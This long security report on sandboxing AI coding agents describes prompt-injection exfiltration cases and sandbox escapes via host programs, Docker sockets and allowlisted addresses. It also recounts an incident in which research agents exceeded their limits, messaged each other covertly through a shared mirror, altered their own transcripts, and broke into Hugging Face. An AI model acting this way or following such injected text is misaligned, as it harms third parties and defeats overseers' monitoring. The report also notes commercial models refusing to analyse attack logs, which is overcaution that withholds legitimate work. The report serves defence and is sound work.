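The new setting has two weaknesses. First, a project's settings file overrides the user's choice, so a downloaded repository could apparently switch a developer's setting back to System unless an administrator has fixed the mode. Second, a developer can allow an exception for a pattern, such as all the text files in one folder, but patterns don't work for sandboxed commands, so Cursor gives those commands the whole folder. An exception for text files at the top of the home folder would give them the entire home folder.

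Developers therefore have to turn on Cursor's fix for the November problem themselves, in the settings. Until they do, the agent can read the same files as before.

### Why Claude sent the credentials 24 times out of 25

In Anthropic's February exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which shows the risk of broad read access. The researcher had placed the request among ordinary setup steps in the prompt.

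Anthropic's model-level defences compare an action with what the user wants, and here the employee had pasted in the instruction themselves. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Asking the employee to approve the step might not have helped much either, since they already believed a colleague needed it. The 24 out of 25 result comes from one prompt, so it isn't a general success rate for such attacks. But the prompt worked without tricking the model into disobeying anyone, so it's hard to see how better training alone would fix the problem.

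Anthropic names two limits that would have worked regardless of anyone's intent. A file rule could have kept the agent out of the credentials folder, and a network rule could have blocked the outside address. Claude Code's default network rule might not have been enough, because it prompts the user about an unfamiliar site and the employee might have approved it. Claude Code's optional strict allowlist blocks unlisted sites without prompting.

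A rule that hides a folder from the agent has to cover every way the agent can read it. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, so a rule that hides a folder from shell commands doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool. The University of Vermont makes the same distinction in its user guidance. A developer can block both with a permission rule that denies the file-reading tool access to the folder, because Claude Code also applies such rules to sandboxed commands, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The web-fetching tool needs separate permission rules.

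After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

File rules protect a secret that is still on the machine, and one mistake in the rules can expose it. A developer can avoid that risk by giving the agent a way to do its job without the secret.

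For web services, the neatest method is a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the password to each request, as in SideKernel. Docker does this for its sandboxes too, so the real password never enters the microVM.

Claude Code has a variation called masking, in which sandboxed commands see a placeholder instead of the real token. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token when a request goes to an approved site. If the agent prints the placeholder, that doesn't expose the real token to the model, and an attacker who receives the placeholder can't log in with it.

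Anthropic's documentation describes several pitfalls and limits of masking. The developer can list the sites that may receive each token, but if the list is empty, every site on the allowlist may receive it. Masking only part of a file requires a pattern that finds the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, the file stays readable by default. Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, which is an experimental feature. On Macs, Claude Code can mask environment variables but blocks credential files instead of masking them, so programs that log in with those files stop working in the sandbox.

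If an agent must hold a real credential, a short-lived token with narrow permissions limits the damage. Anthropic's remote-control feature uses several credentials, each with one purpose and its own expiry.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while the environment installs its software, then removes them before the agent starts. This protects them from the agent, but a malicious package that runs code during installation could still steal them because the setup stage has network access. Developers should therefore provide only the secrets that the installation needs.

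A separate account helps with services that a web proxy can't handle, such as many databases. The developer gives the agent an account that can read a test database and nothing else. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to live systems. A separate account also makes the agent's actions easier to find in the logs. Codex's stronger sandbox on Windows can also use a separate account on the computer itself, running commands as a special user with few rights.

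### Misusing access without holding the key

An agent that can't see a token can still use the access it grants. Suppose a proxy adds a GitHub token to every request, and the token has write access to all of a developer's repositories. A hijacked agent could delete branches in any of them without seeing the token. Docker's SSH forwarding carries the same risk because it lets the agent use a developer's SSH keys without seeing them.

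The proxy is still worth having because an attacker can act only through the sandbox and only while it runs, whereas a stolen key has neither limit. But even with a proxy, developers should give the token no more permissions than they would if the agent held it directly.

Exceptions to the sandbox can undo these protections. On Macs, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running them outside it, where they have the developer's full access and stored logins. These are the tools a developer would most want to sandbox, so an exception should cover a single necessary command, not the whole tool.

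When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. If a rule already allows that command in general, the retry runs without a prompt. While these retries are on, hiding the home folder protects it less than a developer probably expects.

### The case for letting agents read widely

Vendors have a practical reason to allow broad reading. A program may need libraries, certificates and settings from dozens of folders, and nobody can list them all in advance for every project. When the sandbox blocks a read, the error often looks like a broken installation. The agent then wastes time on the wrong problem, or the developer runs the command outside the sandbox, which exposes far more than allowing the read would have.

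Asking the developer to approve each read outside the project would also bring back approval fatigue, which *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) gives as one reason Cursor built its sandbox. And if the network is closed, a secret the agent reads by accident reaches only the model's vendor, which the developer already trusts with their code. The code editor Zed makes the same choice as most of the products above. Its sandboxed commands can read most of the file system but need approval for network access.

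This is a good argument for letting the agent read system folders. It is much weaker for the home folder, where the keys are and where an agent seldom needs anything except the project and a few tools. The argument also depends on a closed network, which Gemini CLI's default Mac profile doesn't provide, and even an approved site can sometimes receive stolen data. Wang and Zheng conclude that a sandbox on a developer's machine must block the rest of the home folder by default.

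Vendors could at least block access to the obvious secrets by default. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox* blocks SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-library logins, but lets commands read the user's general Git settings. Claude Code has no such built-in list. Such a list would miss some secrets, as in the worked example, but it would protect people who never write a rule. Few of them would notice the blocking until they tried to deploy something.

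Some jobs need both private files and the network. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting these into stages. One stage has no network access and reads the private data, and another contacts the outside service but receives only what the first explicitly passes to it. This takes more planning than a single sandbox, so it makes most sense for a job that runs every day.

### A reasonable default for each role

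A platform builder should put only the tenant's workspace and the necessary tools in each sandbox. The agent can then be allowed to read everything inside, because nothing there belongs to another tenant or to the platform. The builder should supply credentials through a proxy where possible, and otherwise through a short-lived token for that tenant.

A developer should turn the sandbox on, hide the home folder, and reopen the project and the tools it needs. In Cursor, this means choosing Workspace mode. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reading outside the working folders, which is simpler than writing path rules. Path rules are easy to get wrong, and makandra's example may contain a mistake. It uses a dot to reopen the project, but the rule is in the user's personal settings, where, according to Anthropic, the dot means Claude's own settings folder. If hiding the home folder breaks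 too much, the developer should at least hide the SSH, cloud and browser folders. Either way, they should remove tokens from the environment.

The developer can test the result by putting a fake password in a file outside the project and asking the agent to open it, first with its file tool and then with a shell command. Both tests are needed because different rules cover the two methods. Commands that the developer types into Claude Code normally run outside the sandbox, so they are usually not a valid test.

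A security team should set the same limits centrally. The first should be a ban on reading credential folders, and users should not be able to override it. In Claude Code, the team should also require the sandbox, stop the program from starting without it, and turn off retries outside it. Cursor's Enterprise plan lets administrators impose Workspace mode and ignore exceptions that individual users add. With Codex, administrators can write their own profiles and restrict users to those. The team should approve the common tool folders before the rules take effect, or it will spend the first week handling requests from developers whose tests no longer run.

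## What can cross a boundary that has not been broken

An agent can stay within every limit of its sandbox and still cause harm outside it. A program on the host may run a file that the agent wrote, or a server on the egress allowlist may forward what the agent sends. The nine questions cover what enters the sandbox, who configures it and who would notice an escape, but not what other software does with the agent's output.

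*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a July 2026 study by Pillar Security, describes seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity (a code editor built around agents). Pillar's researchers found them over several months. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox ran or treated as safe, without attacking the sandbox itself.

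Pillar has a commercial interest here too, but Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products, and Google classified both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities.

### Pillar's seven findings

| Product | What the sandbox overlooked | Outcome, according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Mac features that could run code outside the sandbox | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | A task file that the host later ran on its own | Google lowered the severity |
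| Cursor | A hook in the project's settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unexpected folder | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's own copy of Python, which an extension ran | Fixed |
| Codex | A Git command approved by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0, and OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker's background service | Fixed |

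Pillar sorts these into four types of failure. The first is an incomplete list of forbidden actions. On Macs, Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything except the operations its makers had listed. If an operating system offers 21 ways to start a program and the list blocks 20, an agent can keep trying until it finds the remaining one. Pillar recommends denying everything by default and allowing only what the agent needs. This is safer, but it will break some builds at first, for the same reason a strict read rule does.

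The second type, project settings that other programs execute, accounts for four of the seven findings. Many Python projects contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own copy of Python and its packages. Cursor's sandbox let the agent change that copy because the folder was inside the project. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then started the altered copy while checking which versions of Python were available, so the developer didn't have to run anything.

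In the Git case, Cursor's rules protected Git's settings by location, but Git lets a project keep those settings elsewhere, and the agent could write to a place the rules didn't cover. The hook was in a folder named after Claude Code, another company's product, but Cursor ran Claude Code's hooks too. A Cursor user who checked only Cursor's own settings would have missed the hook.

These flaws are harder to prevent than those that let an agent rewrite its own settings file. A vendor knows where its settings are and can make them read-only, but it can't list every file that every extension might run. Pillar suggests asking for approval when an agent changes a file that starts something automatically, and running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Restricting the helpers is better because it doesn't depend on recognising the dangerous file, but it won't suit every helper.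 A Git extension, for example, may need the developer's login to upload code.

The fourth type is a privileged local service. Docker runs a background service with wide powers over the computer, and other programs send it requests through a local connection called a socket. The sandboxes in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI left the agent able to contact that socket, so it could ask Docker to do work outside the sandbox that the agent wasn't allowed to do itself.

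Blocking the Docker socket would fix this, but many projects use Docker to run their tests. Developers who need Docker could give the agent a separate Docker service inside a virtual machine. Blocking the agent's direct access to files protects very little if the agent can still use the host's Docker service.

### Why a command's name is not enough

The third type is a command approved by its name. Coding agents often have a list of commands they can run without asking for approval. Codex's list included a Git command that displays past changes, which sounds read-only. But some of Git's options write files or start other programs, and Codex didn't check for them. A safe rule has to check the whole command, including its arguments and any settings it will load.

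Even that would not have caught an earlier flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, because the approved command was harmless as written. Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025 and disclosed it on 14 January 2026. According to Docker, which sells a competing form of protection, Cursor checked for separate programs, so it ignored the shell's built-in commands for changing environment variables. Some of these variables name another program to use, for example to display long output.

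A hidden instruction in a README could therefore get the agent to change a variable without asking the developer for approval. When the developer later approved an ordinary Git command, Git would start the attacker's program. The approval prompt showed the command accurately, and even a careful developer would have approved it. The attack worked even when the list of pre-approved commands was empty. Pillar's full demonstration sent the victim's private SSH keys off the machine.

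Cursor rated the flaw High and fixed it in version 2.3, which requires approval for anything the check can't classify. Its documentation now describes the list as best-effort. The security firm Elttam had published research on the underlying trick in 2020, but before coding agents, an attacker generally needed access to the machine to use it.

Pillar concluded in January that the industry should give up command lists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment. This makes sense for a developer with a strict sandbox, because the list then adds little except interruptions. A developer without a strict sandbox would only lose a weak protection.

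Pillar's July study complicates its January advice, because an isolated agent may still write to a live project folder. Docker admits that this is true of its own microVMs. In the default mode, an agent can change the project's Git hooks and build scripts, which may later run on the host. A changed hook doesn't appear in Git's usual list of changes. Docker recommends clone mode for code that nobody has vetted, and developers who follow Pillar's January advice should probably use it too.

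### Google's two downgrades

Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. Google still called one report "of exceptional quality". The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

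Google is right that an attack is less serious if it depends on the user. But developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time, to try a library or review a stranger's contribution. The flaws in Cursor and Codex seem to have needed much the same first step, and OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty for the one in Codex. One of the Antigravity flaws also bypassed Secure Mode, which someone who turns it on could reasonably expect to help against a hostile repository.

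The Next Web also says that three vendors have issued patches. Only Cursor, OpenAI and Google are involved, so this could be true only if The Next Web is counting Google's part in the Docker fix. Pillar marks the Docker issue as fixed but gives one advisory for all three products, so Gemini CLI users should check that the fix covers their version.

### Data that leaves through an approved address

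Network rules can fail in a similar way. The clearest case is a flaw in Claude Cowork that outside researchers reported to Anthropic. Cowork's egress allowlist included Anthropic's own address, because the product can't work without contacting the model. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key, so the files went to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist.

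The allowlist controlled which company received the files, but not which of that company's customers could get them. Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, which reads requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those that carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere for the agent.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this is necessary because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. But code that became root inside the virtual machine, as in the SharedRoot demonstration, might be able to interfere with the proxy, which would be harder to reach if it ran on the host.

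Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds credentials to requests, as SideKernel's does. Developers usually adopt credential injection to keep their own keys secret, but if the proxy always replaces whatever key a request contains, it also prevents an attacker's key from reaching the service.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as granting every function at that address. If a developer allows a code-hosting site so that an agent can download a library, the agent may also be able to upload files, post comments and create public pages there, using any account whose key it can find. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that an agent that takes over an approved service also gains that service's connections.

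### The Vercel finding

In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported that code in Vercel Sandbox, which runs agents in microVMs on Vercel's servers, could send data out through a server it was allowed to contact. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the weakness involved digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. The researchers designed a certificate that made the approved server send a request to a server controlled by the attacker, and the data travelled with that request. The sandbox's firewall did not block the transfer because the sandbox itself never contacted the attacker's server.

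AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Vercel last updated its firewall documentation on 16 September, before AIR's report, and the documentation doesn't mention the flaw or a fix. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule that out.

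Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a related limit. For an ordinary approved site, the firewall reads the unencrypted site name at the start of a connection but not the encrypted request that follows. A program can therefore give an approved name at the start and a different one in the request. If both sites share infrastructure and the provider accepts the mismatch, the request reaches the unapproved site. Many providers reject such requests, but the firewall doesn't by default.

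A customer can set a stricter rule that makes the firewall decrypt the request, check it and open its own connection to the destination. This closes the gap that Vercel documents. It might also stop AIR's method, because the approved server would be connected to the firewall instead of the agent, but neither company has confirmed that. Decryption breaks some programs that don't trust the firewall's certificate.

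Rules about individual requests are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a rule that adds a credential to one type of request still lets other types reach the site unchanged. To allow only uploads to one path, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. A customer who sets no policy gets unrestricted internet access.

For work with sensitive data, the safest choice is to close the network after setup. Both Vercel and Cloudflare let a platform builder install packages and then cut off network access before the agent starts, without restarting the sandbox. Vercel's strictest mode also blocks DNS, the system that turns site names into numerical addresses.

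A DNS lookup can carry a small amount of data in the domain name being looked up. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found that the sandbox mode of Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter allowed DNS lookups, even though it was supposed to have no network access. The researchers could use these lookups to exchange commands and data with code inside the sandbox. How much an attacker could steal depended on the permissions the customer had given the sandbox, which are easy to make too broad.

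Even a proxy that keeps credentials away from the agent can send them to the wrong place. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, that Docker fixed on 30 November 2026. If the author of a kit (a ready-made agent setup) changed it after a developer had installed it, Docker's proxy could send the developer's key to a new destination without asking for approval again, even though the microVM was intact. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Version 0.55.0 makes the proxy check that the developer approved each destination.

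### Testing Pillar's July questions

Pillar's study ends with more questions for vendors. Four concern the routes described above: which files the agent can write, which host programs trust those files, which local services the agent can reach, and which commands skip approval.

The first question is necessary, but a buyer learns little from the answer. Cursor could have truthfully answered "the project folder", which sounds safe. A vendor can also be wrong about its own product. Cursor thought its rules covered Git's settings, but the Git finding showed that they did not.

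The second question is the most useful, because a full answer would have exposed the Python, Git, hook and task-file flaws. It is also the hardest to answer, because the list of programs depends on which extensions a developer has installed, and an update can add to it. A vendor that names a few programs and explains how it restricts the rest gives a better answer than one that claims to have a complete list. Developers can run a small test themselves by asking the agent to add a project task that only prints a message, then closing and reopening the project. If the message appears without a prompt, the editor is running files that the agent wrote.

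Asking which local services an agent can reach would have revealed the Docker socket. It would also have revealed the flaw in the DeepSeek harness, where agents could reach the control interface from inside the sandbox and turn the sandbox off. GitLab's agent sandbox always allows connections to the machine it runs on. This is harmless if nothing is listening there, but an agent could get into a database that has no password. GitLab's customers therefore need to know what runs on that machine as well as what the allowlist permits.

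They also need to know whether the sandbox started. On GitLab, if the job lacks the rights to create the sandbox, the agent runs without one and the log shows only a warning. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make the job fail instead, although a project that supplies its own software image may still get around this.

The question about approval would probably have exposed the Codex flaw, because a reviewer who saw the Git command on the list could have asked about its options. It would have missed CVE-2026-22708, because a Cursor user with an empty list would have answered "none", and Cursor might have said the same. Pillar also suggests asking whether the product judges a command by its name or by what it does, which would have revealed more.

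None of the four questions would have found the Cowork, Vercel or Amazon problems, which involve network traffic. A buyer should also ask what code can do at each approved address, and with whose account. Anthropic could have found the Cowork flaw by asking this about its own address. The question might not have helped Vercel's customers, because few people know what a server does when it checks a certificate.

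### Who has to repair these flaws

Pillar regards these as sandbox failures, arguing that an agent that can write other programs' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". On this view, the agent's maker has to fix the problem, even if another program ran the file. Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel, takes the same position on networks in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. He says containment can fail while the microVM works as designed, and he counts every approved destination as part of the boundary.

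Vercel applied this definition in its $1 million bounty programme in August, which covered attempts to defeat the firewall as well as the microVM, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. By that standard, the flaw AIR discovered two months later is a sandbox failure, and Vercel is responsible for fixing it, even though another company's server forwarded the data.

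Google puts more weight on the user's decision to trust a repository. Amazon said that it intended to allow DNS lookups and told customers to switch network modes or filter the lookups themselves, which leaves the repair to customers. They can at least act on Amazon's answer, because the safer mode exists. But "no network access" is a misleading description of a mode that allows DNS, and customers can't be expected to correct a setting they believe is already strict.

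A developer who is asked to trust a repository is in a worse position, because they would have to read every settings file, know which programs use it, and repeat this after each change the agent makes. Trusting the project's authors also doesn't mean trusting whatever an agent later writes in the folder. Pillar recommends tracking which files came from the user, the repository and the agent, so that software could at least prompt users about the right ones.

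The third view is that the other software is at fault. Git started a program because its settings specified it, and Docker's service carried out a request from the local machine. Anthropic made a similar argument about SharedRoot when it pointed to the flaw in Linux. On this view, the makers of Git, Docker and hundreds of extensions should change how their programs work. Some of them should, but these programs behaved much the same way before agents existed, and people rely on that behaviour. In the Python case, the extension was part of Cursor's own editor, so there was little point in blaming anyone else.

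Research on other kinds of agent also supports putting most of the responsibility on the maker. Pirch and colleagues tested four general-purpose assistants that work across a user's files and accounts. All four enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the part that processed untrusted input, a design that operating systems have long avoided. The researchers think established techniques like those used in operating systems could prevent many of the flaws, though some agent features remain insecure by design. They left out coding agents partly because those run in more tightly controlled environments, but that reason looks weaker since Pillar's study.

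The company that ships the agent is usually best placed to fix the problem, because one update protects everyone who installs it. Cursor and OpenAI made their fixes without waiting for Git to change, and Anthropic fixed Cowork even though the attack began with a file in the user's own folder. A vendor still can't account for every tool on a developer's machine, so developers have to check the extensions and local services they add.

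When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, its customers have to protect themselves. A security team whose developers use Antigravity should find out whether Google has since fixed the two flaws. If it hasn't, the team could require developers to open unfamiliar repositories in a separate virtual machine that runs the whole editor, including its extensions, and holds none of their credentials.

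## Who notices a boundary violation and what happens next

Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, which would not have triggered an alarm at the proxy because the address was on the allowlist. Cohen and Fogel ask platform builders how they detect and respond to escape attempts (question 3), and security teams what would detect a boundary violation (question 8). What staff do after an alert also matters. In June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its own agents. Staff investigated and let the run continue, and two weeks later agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

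### Four kinds of signal

A boundary violation is an attempt, blocked or successful, to do something the sandbox doesn't permit. It can leave several kinds of traces, and different people see different ones.

| Signal | Where it can be recorded | Who usually sees it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked action, such as a refused read | The operating system, sandbox or proxy that refused it | The agent, and perhaps the developer | Everything the rules allow |
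| An unusual action that the rules permit | The proxy, and the service that received the request | Whoever manages the account at that service | Theft that looks like normal work |
| A change on the host, such as a new program or account | Endpoint detection software and cloud account logs | The security team or platform builder | Activity inside a virtual machine |
| Contact between sandboxes | Shared services and the network between hosts | The platform builder | Channels nobody thought to log |

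An agent usually learns about a blocked action at once, because its command fails. It can then try another way while the security team knows nothing about the first attempt. But alerting the team to every blocked action would give it more than it could read. If a company has 300 developers and the sandbox blocks ten actions a day for each, the team would get 3,000 alerts a day, which would take 100 hours to read at two minutes each. A failed download can wait for a weekly report, but a blocked attempt to read the SSH folder followed by a connection to an unknown address should alert someone immediately, even at night.

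Harmful actions are harder to notice when the agent is permitted to take them. Anthropic warns that if malicious instructions in a tool result lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching machine identities, the accounts that programs use to log in to each other. These accounts tend to do the same few things every day, so a change in their behaviour is easier to spot than a change in a person's.

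A tripwire is designed to make a permitted action suspicious. For example, a team can leave a fake password where an agent might find it and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with that password, so there should be few false alarms. The marker that Anthropic staff put in their Slack discussion of the February exercise works similarly.

Endpoint detection software was built to find changes on the host. Elastic, which sells such software, says its existing rules watch for behaviour like that seen at Hugging Face, such as harvesting credentials and moving between clusters. Even if they do, a rule helps only if someone acts on the alert. A change can also look harmless, as when a code editor starts a program from a file the agent wrote.

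Tenants may not be able to see contact between their sandboxes. OpenAI's agents left each other messages in the names of folders on a shared package mirror. A reviewer looking at the record of any one job might have seen little more than requests to the mirror, so someone had to compare many jobs to see a conversation. Even that comparison wouldn't reveal the timing channels that agents used in OpenAI's later tests.

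### Why a stronger sandbox can hide more

Software on the host can record which programs a container's processes start and which files they open, because those processes use the host's kernel. With a microVM, that software can detect only one program using memory and moving data to and from a disk image, whether the agent inside is running tests or searching for passwords.

Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic answered that the isolation that contains Claude also keeps that software out, so it detects only "an opaque hypervisor process". Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. If a company collects its logs once a night, an event could go unread for almost 24 hours. That is nearly twice as long as the agents took to spread across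 several of Hugging Face's clusters.

A company could put a sensor inside the virtual machine, but code that gains root access there may be able to switch it off. A proxy on the host can record connections, and an agent loop on the host can record the commands it sends into the virtual machine, but neither records everything a program does once it starts. A security team will probably need at least two of these records, and it should send them straight to storage that code in the sandbox can't change.

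The behaviour of OpenAI's agents shows why that last precaution is useful. The research organisation METR had access to the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent thought and did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, replacing the real command with a different one. The changes METR saw were small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator would be unwise to rely on a transcript without checking it against another source.

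### What the products record

Pillar's February 2026 table lists violation detection as "Yes" for Claude Code and "No" for Cursor and Gemini CLI. The table doesn't define violation detection, so "Yes" could mean a message on the developer's screen or an alert to a security team. An on-screen message might be enough for a developer working alone, but it doesn't alert the security team.

Other parts of the table were wrong or are now out of date, so a buyer should treat this column as Pillar's finding for February and test the current version.

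Other products' records have gaps too. Codex's activity export is off by default. GitLab's warning about a missing sandbox appears in the job log, so it helps only if someone reads the log. When an agent changed its own permissions in the DeepSeek harness, the harness recorded the change as the user's.

Cohen and Fogel want violation detection on platforms that run strangers' code, but their comparison of eight isolation products, including E2B, Modal and Northflank, covers network control and session length and not detection. A platform builder choosing among these products should ask each vendor for a sample record of a blocked action. The record should identify the sandbox, the command, the rule that blocked it and the time. The builder should also find out how long such records take to arrive.

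### OpenAI's alerts and decisions

The 2026 incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a timeline accurate to the minute. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The first warning came in late May, during earlier training runs. An internal team saw an agent using the package mirror as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

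On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why. ExploitGym tests hacking ability, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. But the research network wasn't the target, and a written list of permitted targets would have made the decision easier.

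The agents' activity overloaded the mirror on 4 July, and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user and unauthorised software, and concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the mirror. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

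The response was serious, but it closed the route the responders had found and left others open. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, and set up a new message board the same day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline shows no internal security alert during this period.

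Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected to the mirror, and responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

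### How long it took, and where the response failed

All times are in UTC. The breach of Hugging Face started at 04:38 on 11 July, when one of its servers first disclosed internal settings.

| From | To | Delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team sees forbidden internet access, late May | Breach of Hugging Face | about six weeks | Acting |
| First alert, 27 June | Breach of Hugging Face | two weeks | Acting |
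| Security incident opened, 5 July | Breach of Hugging Face | 5 days 9 hours | Incomplete repair |
| Internet access regained, 8 July | Alert on 19 July | 11 days 12 hours | Detecting |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours | Detecting |
| Alert on 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Acting |

The long silence after 8 July was a failure to detect, but OpenAI already had some of the technology it needed. It monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and in most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this monitoring didn't cover the tests involved in the incident.

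Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems came after the final alert. The agents read the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted just over eight hours later. The alert showed only odd account activity, so responders had to work out which tests were causing it before they knew what to stop.

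All three alerts came at a weekend. The 19 July alert arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty, so the timing may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to check weekend cover.

The late-May warning may have been the most valuable. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training the highly persistent model on 11 June, and that model could use the mirror and benefit from earlier messages. OpenAI later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. If the team's observation had led to a repair within two weeks, that model might have trained without the message board. Stopping the single run on 27 June would have helped less, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came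 from runs that started later.

Axios reads OpenAI's report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

### One credential for many jobs

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential meant for installing software from the package mirror. The credential also let agents write files, so agents in jobs that OpenAI intended to keep apart could leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw. When agents found a way to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's on 26 June, many other jobs had the same ordinary credential.

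Agents then shared each discovery through the message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could get them. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

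A shared credential also makes the logs less useful. If a thousand jobs log in under one name, the mirror's log lists them all as one user, and an investigator needs other records to find the job that wrote a particular message. Revoking the credential also interrupts every job at once.

Separate credentials wouldn't have been enough, because after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, the agents found a way to write to the mirror without logging in. The mirror also needed to stop each job from seeing what the others had stored.

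### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face uses AI models to sort through its security records, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a combination of signals from those records revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face's later technical account was more critical. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time and the alerts were given too low a severity. The two accounts are compatible if someone connected the signals late. The intruders had spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekends had been a weakness.

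Good records made up for some of this afterwards. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of recovering about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Investigators took them from logs on a sandbox the agents had used and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. A company that had kept only a summary of each connection couldn't have recovered the rest.

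Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the logs, because the commercial AI models it tried first refused material that looked like an attack. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. A security team planning to use AI this way should test its chosen model on realistic attack records in advance. It should also limit what the model can do, because text an attacker left in a log could contain instructions for the agent reading it.

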